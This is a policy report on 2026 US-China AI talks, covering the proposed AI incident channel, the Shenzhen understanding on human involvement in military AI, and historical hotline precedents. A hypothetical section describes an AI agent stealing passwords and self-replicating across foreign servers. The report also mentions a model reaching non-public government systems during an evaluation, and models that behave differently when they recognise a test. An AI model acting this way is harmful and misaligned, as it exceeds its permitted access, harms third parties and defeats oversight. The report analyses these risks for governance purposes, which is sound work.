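Putting Bessent in charge had advantages. He is close to Trump, can take problems directly to him, and regularly meets senior Chinese officials. He also took up AI because of a specific danger to the banking system, which is easier to discuss with a foreign government than a general fear of powerful AI.

But the Treasury has little experience with AI policy, and Bessent's small staff has to rely on other departments for technical knowledge, some of which want a larger role. His focus on banks and hacking may also leave less time for biological weapons or models that escape human control, risks the Treasury is poorly equipped to assess.

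The other difficulty is that Bessent bargains with the same people over trade. On 30 July he and Greer called He to press for rare earth deliveries and farm purchases (TTNews, 2026). In 2025 the United States had already eased controls on chip design software in return for supplies of magnets, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask which American chips they might get in return for a promise on AI safety. Singer argues that the United States should reject any such "chips for safety" deal. That may be harder for an official who is also trying to extend a trade truce than for one responsible only for AI.

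In May Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks, by mid-July at the latest. In late July Reuters reported that the governments were planning to meet in September but had not settled the agenda, the location or most of the participants. Triolo told Reuters that a first meeting might at best agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

### Is mistrust a better explanation?

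Distrust between the two governments is a simpler explanation for the slow progress, as analysts argued in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Some Chinese experts worry that joint testing would let American intelligence agencies study Chinese models, since a thorough test can require access to a model's weights, code and training data. Others doubt that an American promise would survive the next election. Kimmel cites an article in Chinese state media accusing the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

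The danger of hacking led the two governments to resume talks, but they also have good reason to distrust each other on the subject. After the summit, Trump told reporters that he had raised Chinese cyberattacks and that Xi had responded by bringing up American ones. Trump said that "what they do, we do too."

The presidents' growing fear of what AI models could do explains the timing better than their level of trust in each other. The trade truce had calmed relations since October 2025, but for months it did not lead to AI talks. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" copying of American models, yet the presidents agreed to talks within a month.

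The delay after the summit fits the institutional explanation better, because officials still could not say who would attend even though the leaders had agreed to talk. But this is weak evidence, since the governments may have wanted to delay the first meeting until just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and the Geneva talks also took six months to arrange.

Weak institutions are the more immediate obstacle to modest technical work, while mistrust rules out more ambitious work, such as joint inspections. If both governments had excellent testing agencies, their experts could compare definitions and published methods, but China would still refuse to hand over an unreleased model and the NSA would still keep its threshold secret. Even if the governments trusted each other completely, they would need officials who understood the tests and had the authority to act on them. The Asia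 Society similarly accepts that mistrust is fundamental and argues that weak institutions explain why agreements between leaders so often lead to little practical cooperation.

According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Governments can set up such a line even if they don't trust each other much and neither has a testing agency.

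## The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel

The United States proposed an AI incident line to Chinese officials on 20 September 2026. Within five days, the White House had announced that the two countries would set one up. That left little time to work out how the line would operate, and the main details were still not public in mid-November.

### The New York round

Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the bank lent the space because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close off much of midtown. The bank took no part in the talks.

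Bessent suggested that the two governments tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He told reporters that "more transparency between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" was very important, and described the idea as a communication channel, not a treaty. Greer said the talks had left out export controls on AI chips and chip-making machines, which China has long wanted to reopen. American officials had also ruled out discussing the controls before the 2024 Geneva talks began.

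The Chinese response was cautious. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they covered AI. Xinhua's summary listed AI beside trade and investment but did not mention the American proposal. The two sides agreed to meet again about AI but did not set a date, place or format. According to an earlier Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, the Americans also meant to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The AI items the governments announced after the summit include nothing like this.

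On 24 September, a MOFCOM spokesperson said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" in New York under their trade consultation mechanism, Global Times reported. The foreign ministry had led for China at the earlier talks in Geneva.

Moving AI into the trade talks means that trade disputes could disrupt the incident line, much as the dispute over Taiwan interrupted military talks in 2022. If the same officials run the tariff talks and the incident line, they could refuse to answer calls during a dispute over rare earths.

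### What the two governments announced

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The presidents had to divide their time among AI, the war in Iran, where Trump wanted China to use its influence, and American arms sales to Taiwan, which Xi wanted stopped, according to WPLG's *The Latest* (2026). The White House posted its fact sheet late on Friday night. China published its list of eight outcomes on Saturday, and the business outlet Caixin singled out the incident channel in the headline of its report, *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026).

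The table below compares the English texts as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes them. The last row draws on the rest of the fact sheet.

| Item | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
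| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, for AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |

In the two texts, both governments call the November meeting the "next exchange", so they apparently count the New York talks as the first. Both also say they have agreed to establish the incident channel, but neither announced that it was working.

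China has not adopted the term "super intelligence" in its public documents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), its bulletin on the deal, uses "AI" throughout, as do the foreign ministry's remarks of 28 September. An October commentary, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, throughout, including in the names of both the dialogue and the channel. Xi may have told Trump in private that he did not object to the American term. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in American usage, according to the White House.

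The difference is mostly harmless in a press release but could cause trouble in an operating manual. A literal Chinese translation of "super intelligence" suggests a machine that surpasses humans, so a duty officer in Beijing might take "SI incident" to mean something much rarer than the Americans meant.

Each government also told its own audience that the dialogue would have limits. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In Beijing, a foreign reporter asked spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether China was changing its position, since the arrangement looked more like the American idea of narrow safety talks and warnings than like China's broader programme. Guo answered that the United Nations should remain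 the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, as Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reported. The reporter's question was reasonable, since China accepted an American proposal within a week, but China gave up little by accepting it because the text does not oblige either country to report anything.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The two governments also promised faster work on crisis communication between their militaries. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* cited analysts who saw no major breakthrough in the summit but thought its working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

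### What an incident channel needs

Setting up a phone line or a shared inbox is easier than working out how to use it. Someone first has to notice an incident and tell the government. Officials then have to decide whether it is serious enough to report, and they need to know whom to contact, what they may disclose and how quickly they must report it. The receiving government has to know what the sender expects in return.

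Bessent gave the fullest American description of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. It would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen after one.

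| Part | What officials have to settle | What they have said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Who watches for incidents, and how a company's report reaches the government | Nothing |
| Threshold | Which incidents call for a message | "National security events" in the September proposal and "serious incidents" in Bessent's speech, with no definition of either |
| Sender and receiver | Named offices, with someone on duty at all hours | Nothing |
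| Content | What a warning must include and what it may leave out | Nothing |
| Time limit | Hours or days from discovery to warning | "Promptly", with no number |
| Follow-up | What the receiver does, and what the sender reports later | Nothing |

As Bessent described it, the warning would come from the country whose model caused the incident. He did not say whether the other country could use the line to ask a question. That matters because the victim of a break-in sometimes notices it before the side responsible does.

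The most detailed Chinese coverage is a commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. It cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to discuss the specifics in November. The commentary proposes rules on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and on what happens to a government that fails to report. The last proposal goes further than anything American officials have said in public, but the Chinese government has not adopted the commentary as its position.

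Yuyuan Tantian also gives a reason for the channel that Bessent did not mention. Reports would build a record of past cases, and without one nobody could learn how the risks are changing. Such a record needs many reports, including minor ones, whereas a crisis line should carry few messages so that each one gets attention. One reporting threshold is unlikely to suit both purposes, and the governments may need a routine exchange of reports alongside the emergency line.

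### A hypothetical example

This case is hypothetical and its numbers are invented. A company in Seattle uses an AI agent to maintain its websites. The agent is a program that describes a situation to an AI model, gets back an instruction, carries it out and repeats. One Monday the agent runs out of budget in the middle of a task. To keep going, it takes passwords from an old file and copies itself to 40 servers that belong to companies in Shenzhen. It keeps finding passwords, and the number of servers it runs on doubles every six hours.

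Small cross-border incidents involving AI systems have already happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records, according to EconoTimes.

**Detection.** The Seattle company sees only an odd pattern in its logs, while the companies in Shenzhen see somebody breaking in from an American address. Chinese officials may therefore hear of the incident first, and they would know only that the intruder came from the United States. The September texts don't require the Seattle company to tell the US government, so the government may have no warning to pass on.

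After 24 hours, the agent is on 640 servers and has damaged nothing. An American official looking for a "national security event" would probably not send a message, but a Chinese official who had read Yuyuan Tantian, which names models escaping control as the kind of case to report, would expect one. Both would be acting reasonably, because their sides published descriptions that imply different thresholds for reporting.

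If the American official decides to send a warning anyway, and the channel runs through the Treasury as the negotiations did, the message goes to He Lifeng's staff, who are 12 or 13 hours ahead and probably asleep. They then have to find the officials in other ministries who can order companies to disconnect their servers.

A useful warning would list the infected servers, the stolen passwords and some way to recognise the agent's traffic. Those details would also reveal to the Chinese government how the American company monitors its systems. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with non-sensitive technical information. In an emergency, however, the sensitive details may be the ones that help.

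How to stop the agent depends on where its model is. If the agent sends its questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can cut off access and the agent's copies stop working. If the agent runs on a model with published weights, it can copy the model along with itself, and technicians have to clean every server. The worst case for Washington would be an agent that had copied an unpublished American model to a server in Shenzhen, because an accurate warning would tell Chinese officials where to find the model.

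**Time limit.** After 48 hours the agent is on 10,240 servers, 16 times as many as a day earlier. An official who took a day to consult lawyers could still claim to have acted promptly, because nobody has defined "promptly".

Chinese technicians wipe the servers, which also destroys much of the evidence. Beijing asks for the Seattle company's logs to confirm that the break-in was an accident, but the company's lawyers refuse. The American and Chinese experts who met in Thailand in 2024 had the same problem in their war game.

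A government might well decide to say nothing. By sending a warning, it would admit that a company under its authority had broken into foreign computers, which may invite claims for damages. It would also reveal what it can and cannot detect. If the incident looks containable, officials can hope to resolve it before anyone notices. They may also need time to check that the program does not belong to one of their own intelligence agencies. The receiving government also has reason to doubt a warning, because a country that had launched a deliberate attack could use the channel to call it an accident.

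The main argument for reporting an incident is that silence looks worse if the other side finds out. Tsinghua CISS warned that incidents of this type "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". Christopher LaRoche made a similar point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which EconoTimes cites, arguing that one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack because the two lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Governments seem most likely to use the channel when the other country has already noticed the incident or will notice it soon. They have much less reason to use it for a near miss that only they know about.

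The case might be harder if the agent had belonged to a Chinese company, because an agent built on published Chinese weights could run on the stolen servers without a connection to its maker. The Chinese government could send a prompt and honest warning and still be unable to turn the agent off.

### The Moscow hotline and later agreements

Berkowitz noted that some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis, one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Eight months after the crisis, in June 1963, American and Soviet negotiators signed a memorandum in Geneva to set up the link, and the two governments opened it that August. Each side wrote in its own language so that the receiving side could translate with care.

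The memorandum was short, but it covered several things that the AI channel's public texts still lack. It specified the equipment, the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link. It made each government responsible for keeping the line working and for delivering messages promptly to its leader. Operators sent test messages every hour.

The best-known early use of the line came during the Six-Day War of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. The Soviet navy could see the planes but could not have known their purpose. A warning about a runaway AI agent would similarly explain something that the other side can already see.

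The hotline needed no threshold for reporting, because the leaders themselves decided when to write, and neither was likely to overlook a nuclear crisis. An AI incident would probably begin with an engineer at a company, and a president might be the last to hear of it. The agreement on nuclear accidents that Washington and Moscow signed in September 1971 is a better model for AI incidents. It listed events that required immediate notice, including an unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and signs of interference with missile warning systems. The two governments agreed on that list eight years after they set up the hotline, so the lack of detail in the September 2026 texts is not in itself a sign of failure.

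Governments worked out even more of the details after the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. That September, countries adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which China and the United States have both joined. It specifies what kind of release a country must report and what facts to include, such as the time, place and likely cause, and it requires each country to name a contact point. The comparison with AI has limits, because neighbouring countries can measure radiation themselves, while a copied program leaves no such trail. But the two governments have already accepted a duty to report their own accidents in another dangerous field.

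### Unanswered calls between the American and Chinese militaries

The record of American calls to China is less encouraging. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral, knew senior Chinese officers, but his calls went unanswered for hours. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

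The two defence ministries agreed on a dedicated telephone link in 2008, so the equipment was in place when an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, right after the shooting. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

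These failures had different causes. The most likely explanation for 2001 is that no Chinese official wanted to speak before the leadership had settled on its version of events. In 2023 the Chinese government refused openly, to show its anger. Chinese strategists have also long suspected that crisis lines make American forces bolder near China's coast by making encounters seem less risky.

An AI channel could avoid some of this if technical staff ran it and used it for written notices. An engineer can acknowledge a list of infected servers without saying who was to blame or waiting for the Communist Party leadership to agree on a position. But the channel described in the public record connects Bessent and He Lifeng, who are senior political figures, so any message between them will carry political weight. The 2015 cyber hotline was closer to a working-level tool, but it became part of a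 dialogue that the next American administration replaced.

Regular tests would help as well. The Moscow line's operators tested it every hour to confirm that it worked and that somebody was at the other end. Washington and Beijing could exchange a harmless daily message, and if one went unanswered, both governments would learn of a problem before they needed the line. Neither has announced plans to do this.

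### The round due in November

The two sides had overlapping but different expectations for November. Besides the alert channel, Bessent expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian wanted the governments to begin by agreeing on categories of risk, such as what counts as serious loss of control, and to include the views of more countries. Reporting rules were the only subject on both lists. China's official summary named no specific topics.

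It is unclear whether the round took place. There is no known account of it from either government or the press, and no known announcement that the incident channel has opened.

The last reports from before the deadline do not settle the question. On 17 November EconoTimes wrote that the governments had not announced a date. Bessent had said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November would advance the dialogue, so officials may have discussed AI there and counted that as the exchange. But on 24 November, after the presidents had left Shenzhen, Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still had a caption describing the next dialogue as set for November.

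A private meeting is possible, though both governments published summaries of their 2024 talks in Geneva. A delay seems at least as likely, since the first AI talks also began about two months later than Bessent had predicted. A delay would not mean that the two countries had stopped talking about AI, since they reached a separate understanding on its military uses in November. At the presidents' planned meeting in Miami, both governments could say what happened to the round.

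## The November 2026 understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit. It was their third meeting of the year, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent told the television network CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No known Chinese statement confirms this.

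### Bessent's wording

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" is the administration's term for AI. He added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

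A rule about "any" military decision would cover a drone's decision to fire at a single truck, while a rule about "major" actions would not. Nobody has said which actions count as "major", so an AI system that sank a patrol boat on its own would break the first rule but might not break the second. The sentence about launching an operation is narrower still, because it would allow software to run everything after a general gave the order to start.

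Bessent was answering questions on television and probably did not mean to describe three different promises. But without a published text, outsiders cannot tell which one the presidents accepted. Reuters also reported that the agreement required "other safeguards", which it did not list.

It is also unclear which activities count as military. In the same interview Bessent complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If an AI agent shut down a port's computers during a crisis, different people might call that a major military action, a minor one or an intelligence operation.

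### What each government published

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account in English. Xi said the two countries should work together against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Neither this account nor the Chinese-language readout mentions weapons, armed forces or military decisions. The Chinese military's English website carried a slightly different translation of the Xinhua report, with "safety risks" instead of "security risks", but it does not mention military decisions either.

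Xinhua says Xi called for human control of AI, whereas it says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. According to Xinhua's report of their September talks at the White House, Xi had already told Trump that humans must keep control of AI.

The Chinese-language readout names four officials who joined Xi, none of them a military officer: Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming, the party chief of Guangdong province. It uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's remarks and the Chinese for "super intelligence" in Trump's. It does not mention the AI dialogue due that month or the incident channel. In October, Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told China's state broadcaster that as far as he knew the channel was already operating.

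On the day of Bessent's interview, the White House issued a fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026). But only a Chinese statement could show that Xi accepted the military terms.

The understanding therefore rests on an American official's report of a private conversation. Xi may well have agreed, since the idea fits what he said in public. But if the United States accused the Chinese military of breaking the understanding, Chinese officials could point out that their own account of the meeting contained no such promise. The American side is somewhat more committed because Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the president's position, but Bessent cannot give orders to the armed forces. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed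 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### What "a human involved" can mean

People who write rules for autonomous weapons usually ask what the human does and when. The common terms are "in the loop" for a person who must approve an attack, "on the loop" for one who can stop it, and "out of the loop" for one who can do neither.

| What the human does | What the machine does | Example |
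|---|---|---|
| Approves each attack after looking at the target | Finds the target and guides the weapon | A drone pilot confirms a missile shot |
| Picks the target | Follows and hits it | A homing missile chases the aircraft a pilot has chosen |
| Watches and can stop the attack | Chooses targets and fires | A ship's defensive gun runs in automatic mode |
| Sets the area, time and type of target before launch | Searches and attacks without further contact | A drone circles until it detects an enemy radar |
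| Orders the operation | Plans it, assigns targets and attacks | Software runs a campaign that a commander has started |

A human is "involved" in every row of this table. The word would exclude only a machine that started a fight without orders while nobody was watching.

Approval also means little if the person giving it cannot judge the attack. Operators need enough time, some information that does not come from the machine, and the freedom to refuse. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. British investigators found that the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire and had been trained to trust the system.

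### A swarm, a ship's defences and a target list

Suppose a commander sends 200 drones to destroy air defence radars inside a marked area. The drones have 30 minutes of flying time and divide the targets among themselves. If one operator had to approve every attack and spent 20 seconds on each, 200 approvals would take about 67 minutes, more than twice the flying time. Jamming could also cut the radio link, and the drones would have to attack without approval or return without attacking.

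If Bessent's "any" means that a human must approve each attack, the commander could not use the swarm this way. If it means only that a human must be involved somewhere, drawing the boundary and ordering the launch would be enough. The rule on major actions is also ambiguous, because each drone destroys one radar, a small act, but the 200 attacks together could start a war. Officials could therefore allow or forbid the swarm by choosing whether to judge the attacks separately or together.

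Missile defence leaves even less time for human approval. An anti-ship missile that flies at 900 metres a second and comes into view 27 kilometres away will hit the ship in 30 seconds. The American and Chinese navies both have rapid-firing guns that can detect, track and shoot at such missiles automatically. Sailors decide when to switch on the automatic mode and can turn it off. Requiring a human to approve each burst of fire would make these guns nearly useless against several missiles at once, so it is very unlikely that either president meant to accept such a requirement. Many of these guns run on fixed rules written decades ago, and it is unclear whether such software counts as "super intelligence".

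An officer working from an AI-generated target list is formally in charge but may decide very little. Software combines phone records, images and intelligence reports, then suggests people or buildings to attack, and the officer approves or rejects each one. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers using an Israeli system called Lavender often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied that the system chose targets and said that analysts checked each one independently. Every version of Bessent's wording would allow the practice +972 described, because a human approved each strike.

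On 19 September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship that an intelligence report linked to nuclear material. Just before they acted, an officer re-examined the report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The state broadcaster had a reason to choose this story, which it used in a programme about the dangers of the American military's rush into AI. A human analyst was involved from the start, but the useful safeguard was an officer with the time to question the report and the authority to stop the boarding.

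### The rules both militaries already had

The main American rule is a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a human to approve each attack.

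The directive does not ban autonomous weapons either. Senior officials must review most of them before development begins and again before the forces receive them, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in urgent cases. Weapons that only attack targets a human has selected do not need a review, nor do human-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or very large attacks, such as the ship's gun described above. The Pentagon could approve the drone swarm after a review.

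In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and for clear accountability through the chain of command. The fact sheet does not mention human approval of attacks. Accountability is a different safeguard, since a commander can answer for a strike without having seen the target beforehand.

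The memorandum also requires the defence secretary to issue a new version of the weapons directive, and requires an annual review of important guidance. Suppliers must get approval before disabling or modifying an AI system that the forces depend on. This protects soldiers from losing a tool in combat, but it also prevents a company from switching off its model in protest at how the military is using it.

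Trump's memorandum replaced one that Biden issued in October 2024. Biden's came with a framework that turned the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions into a ban on removing that human. The June fact sheet does not mention nuclear weapons, so it is unclear whether the new rules keep the ban. In a December 2024 defence law, Congress separately endorsed the principle of human action in nuclear decisions, so American policy on this does not rest on the memorandum alone.

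The US government is generally moving towards faster adoption of military AI. Early in 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House.

China has not published an internal rule comparable to the American directive, so its position must be inferred from its diplomats' submissions to the United Nations. In April 2018 the Chinese delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. The American analyst Elsa Kania noted that on the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms.

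The Chinese definition was also very narrow. To meet it, a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human control for its whole mission, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that went beyond human expectations. Few militaries would want a weapon that nobody could stop. In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control, can be suspended at any time, and can comply with the laws of war. A swarm with a reliable stop command would probably count as acceptable.

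The test in American policy is whether people exercised enough judgment in designing and using a weapon, and in Chinese policy it is whether people can stop it. Both policies allow a machine to select and attack a target that no human has seen. A strict rule on "any" military decision would therefore forbid things that both countries permit, including their ships' automatic guns. A rule that no major operation may begin without a human decision would not forbid anything either country is known to do or plan, because presidents and generals already make those decisions.

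The understanding will probably change nothing in either military for now. Neither government is known to have ordered changes to its weapons, training or procedures because of it. Any effect is most likely to appear in the revised American directive. If the Pentagon added a requirement for human approval of certain attacks, that could be a practical result of what Bessent said, or a change the Pentagon wanted anyway.

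### How far it goes beyond Lima

In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi called for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but only for prudence and responsibility in other military AI. The Shenzhen understanding is broader, but its wording is looser and its record is poorer.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wording | Both governments' readouts | Bessent's interview |
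| Weapons that require a human role | Nuclear | All, as far as the wording goes |
| Human role | "Control" over the decision | "Involved" in the decision |
| Decisions covered | The decision to use the weapons | "Any" military decision, or only "major" actions |

Under the Lima wording, a human had to make the decision. Bessent's phrase about decisions "that SI makes", taken literally, could let a machine make the decision as long as a person had some part in it. He was speaking loosely, but negotiators would have to correct the phrase before putting it in a written agreement.

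The understanding could help most with nuclear early warning, which the Lima sentence did not cover. A software finding that a missile attack has begun could count as one of the military decisions that must involve a human, in which case officers would have to check the warning before it reached the president. Nothing in the public record shows that Trump and Xi discussed this.

The two presidents also held talks with Vladimir Putin that day on subjects including nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Russia had opposed such language before, so a shared sentence on AI from all three countries would have meant more than another from just the United States and China.

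### Whether a vague promise is worth having

The phrase "a human being involved" at least refers to something people do, which the Lima call for prudence did not. Officers and officials on either side could cite the phrase when they argue against a system that leaves people out. The statement also came from an administration that has discarded much of Biden's AI policy, which suggests that support for human involvement may survive a change of party in Washington. Bessent argued that the principle had "nothing to do with competition". He is probably right on this narrow point, since neither country gains from a war that its own software started.

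Vague diplomatic statements have sometimes lasted. In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but they set out no way to enforce this. Diplomats kept quoting the sentence, and in January 2022 the leaders of five nuclear powers, including China, repeated it. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. The statement did not prevent Putin from making nuclear threats, but it made them more awkward to defend because other governments judged them against what he had endorsed.

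Unlike the sentence Reagan and Gorbachev published in a joint statement, the Shenzhen understanding has no common wording. A government could meet most versions of it by putting a person almost anywhere in the process, so it would be very hard to breach. A commander who approved a list of a thousand machine-selected targets without reading it would have complied, and so would one who launched a drone swarm and then stopped supervising it.

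The understanding could also create false confidence. If American officials believe that China has ruled out autonomous attacks, and a Chinese drone fires on its own in the Taiwan Strait, they may assume that Beijing ordered the shot. Chinese officials could make the same mistake about an American drone.

The critics have the stronger case as long as only Bessent has described the agreement. The easiest improvement would be for China to publish the same sentence, as it did after Lima. A more useful text would specify which attacks a human must approve individually and what that person must be able to see. It would also exempt defences against incoming missiles so that both navies could accept it.

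## What the talks should cover and whether promises can be checked

The agreed subject of the new dialogue, the "risks and benefits" of AI, is broad enough for almost any agenda. American and Chinese experts have proposed several, ranging from exchanging notes on testing to limiting how much computation anyone may use to train a model. They disagree most about whether to trade chips for promises on safety and what to do with the powerful models that Chinese companies publish for anyone to download.

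### Proposals for the agenda

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want government specialists from both countries to meet regularly and compare how they test models. The specialists would start with tests for hacking, for help with building biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and for unreliable output, such as defective code, that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would give anything up, and each government would act for its own reasons, as with the 2024 nuclear statement. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel" action.

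Singer, Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie, compares model evaluations to crash tests for cars and would begin with "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. Experts could explain how they organise such a team, but Singer thinks they should not share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data. These limits are sensible, but they exclude much of what a tester would most like to know.

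At a Brookings event in October 2026, Sheehan named two problems that experts could discuss without either country accepting a binding restraint: how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, and how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", starting with limited or already public information about incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

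Chinese scholars often want a wider agenda. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would include AI-enabled fraud and AI in nuclear command, and wants developing countries to have a say in any rules. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would add employment, climate change and public health. But Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposes technical exchanges much like those Brookings and Carnegie experts have in mind.

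The larger difference is over access to American technology. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at the centre where Cai is deputy director, calls chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". Chinese institutions have also sought access to American models. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and Anthropic's programme for fixing software with the model grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep such access off the agenda because they agree with Triolo that it is "politically radioactive" in Washington.

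American sceptics want to concede as little as possible. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) opposed any agreement that weakens controls on advanced chips or the machines that make them. Harding also doubted that "non-enforceable or non-verifiable guardrails" would do much to constrain China. Members of Congress have also proposed bills to limit chip sales and stop smuggling. These positions don't rule out talks, but they leave American negotiators with little to offer.

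Negotiators may learn about the other side even if they concede nothing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, as saying that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chu also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, which would give a Chinese official who read it good reason to say very little.

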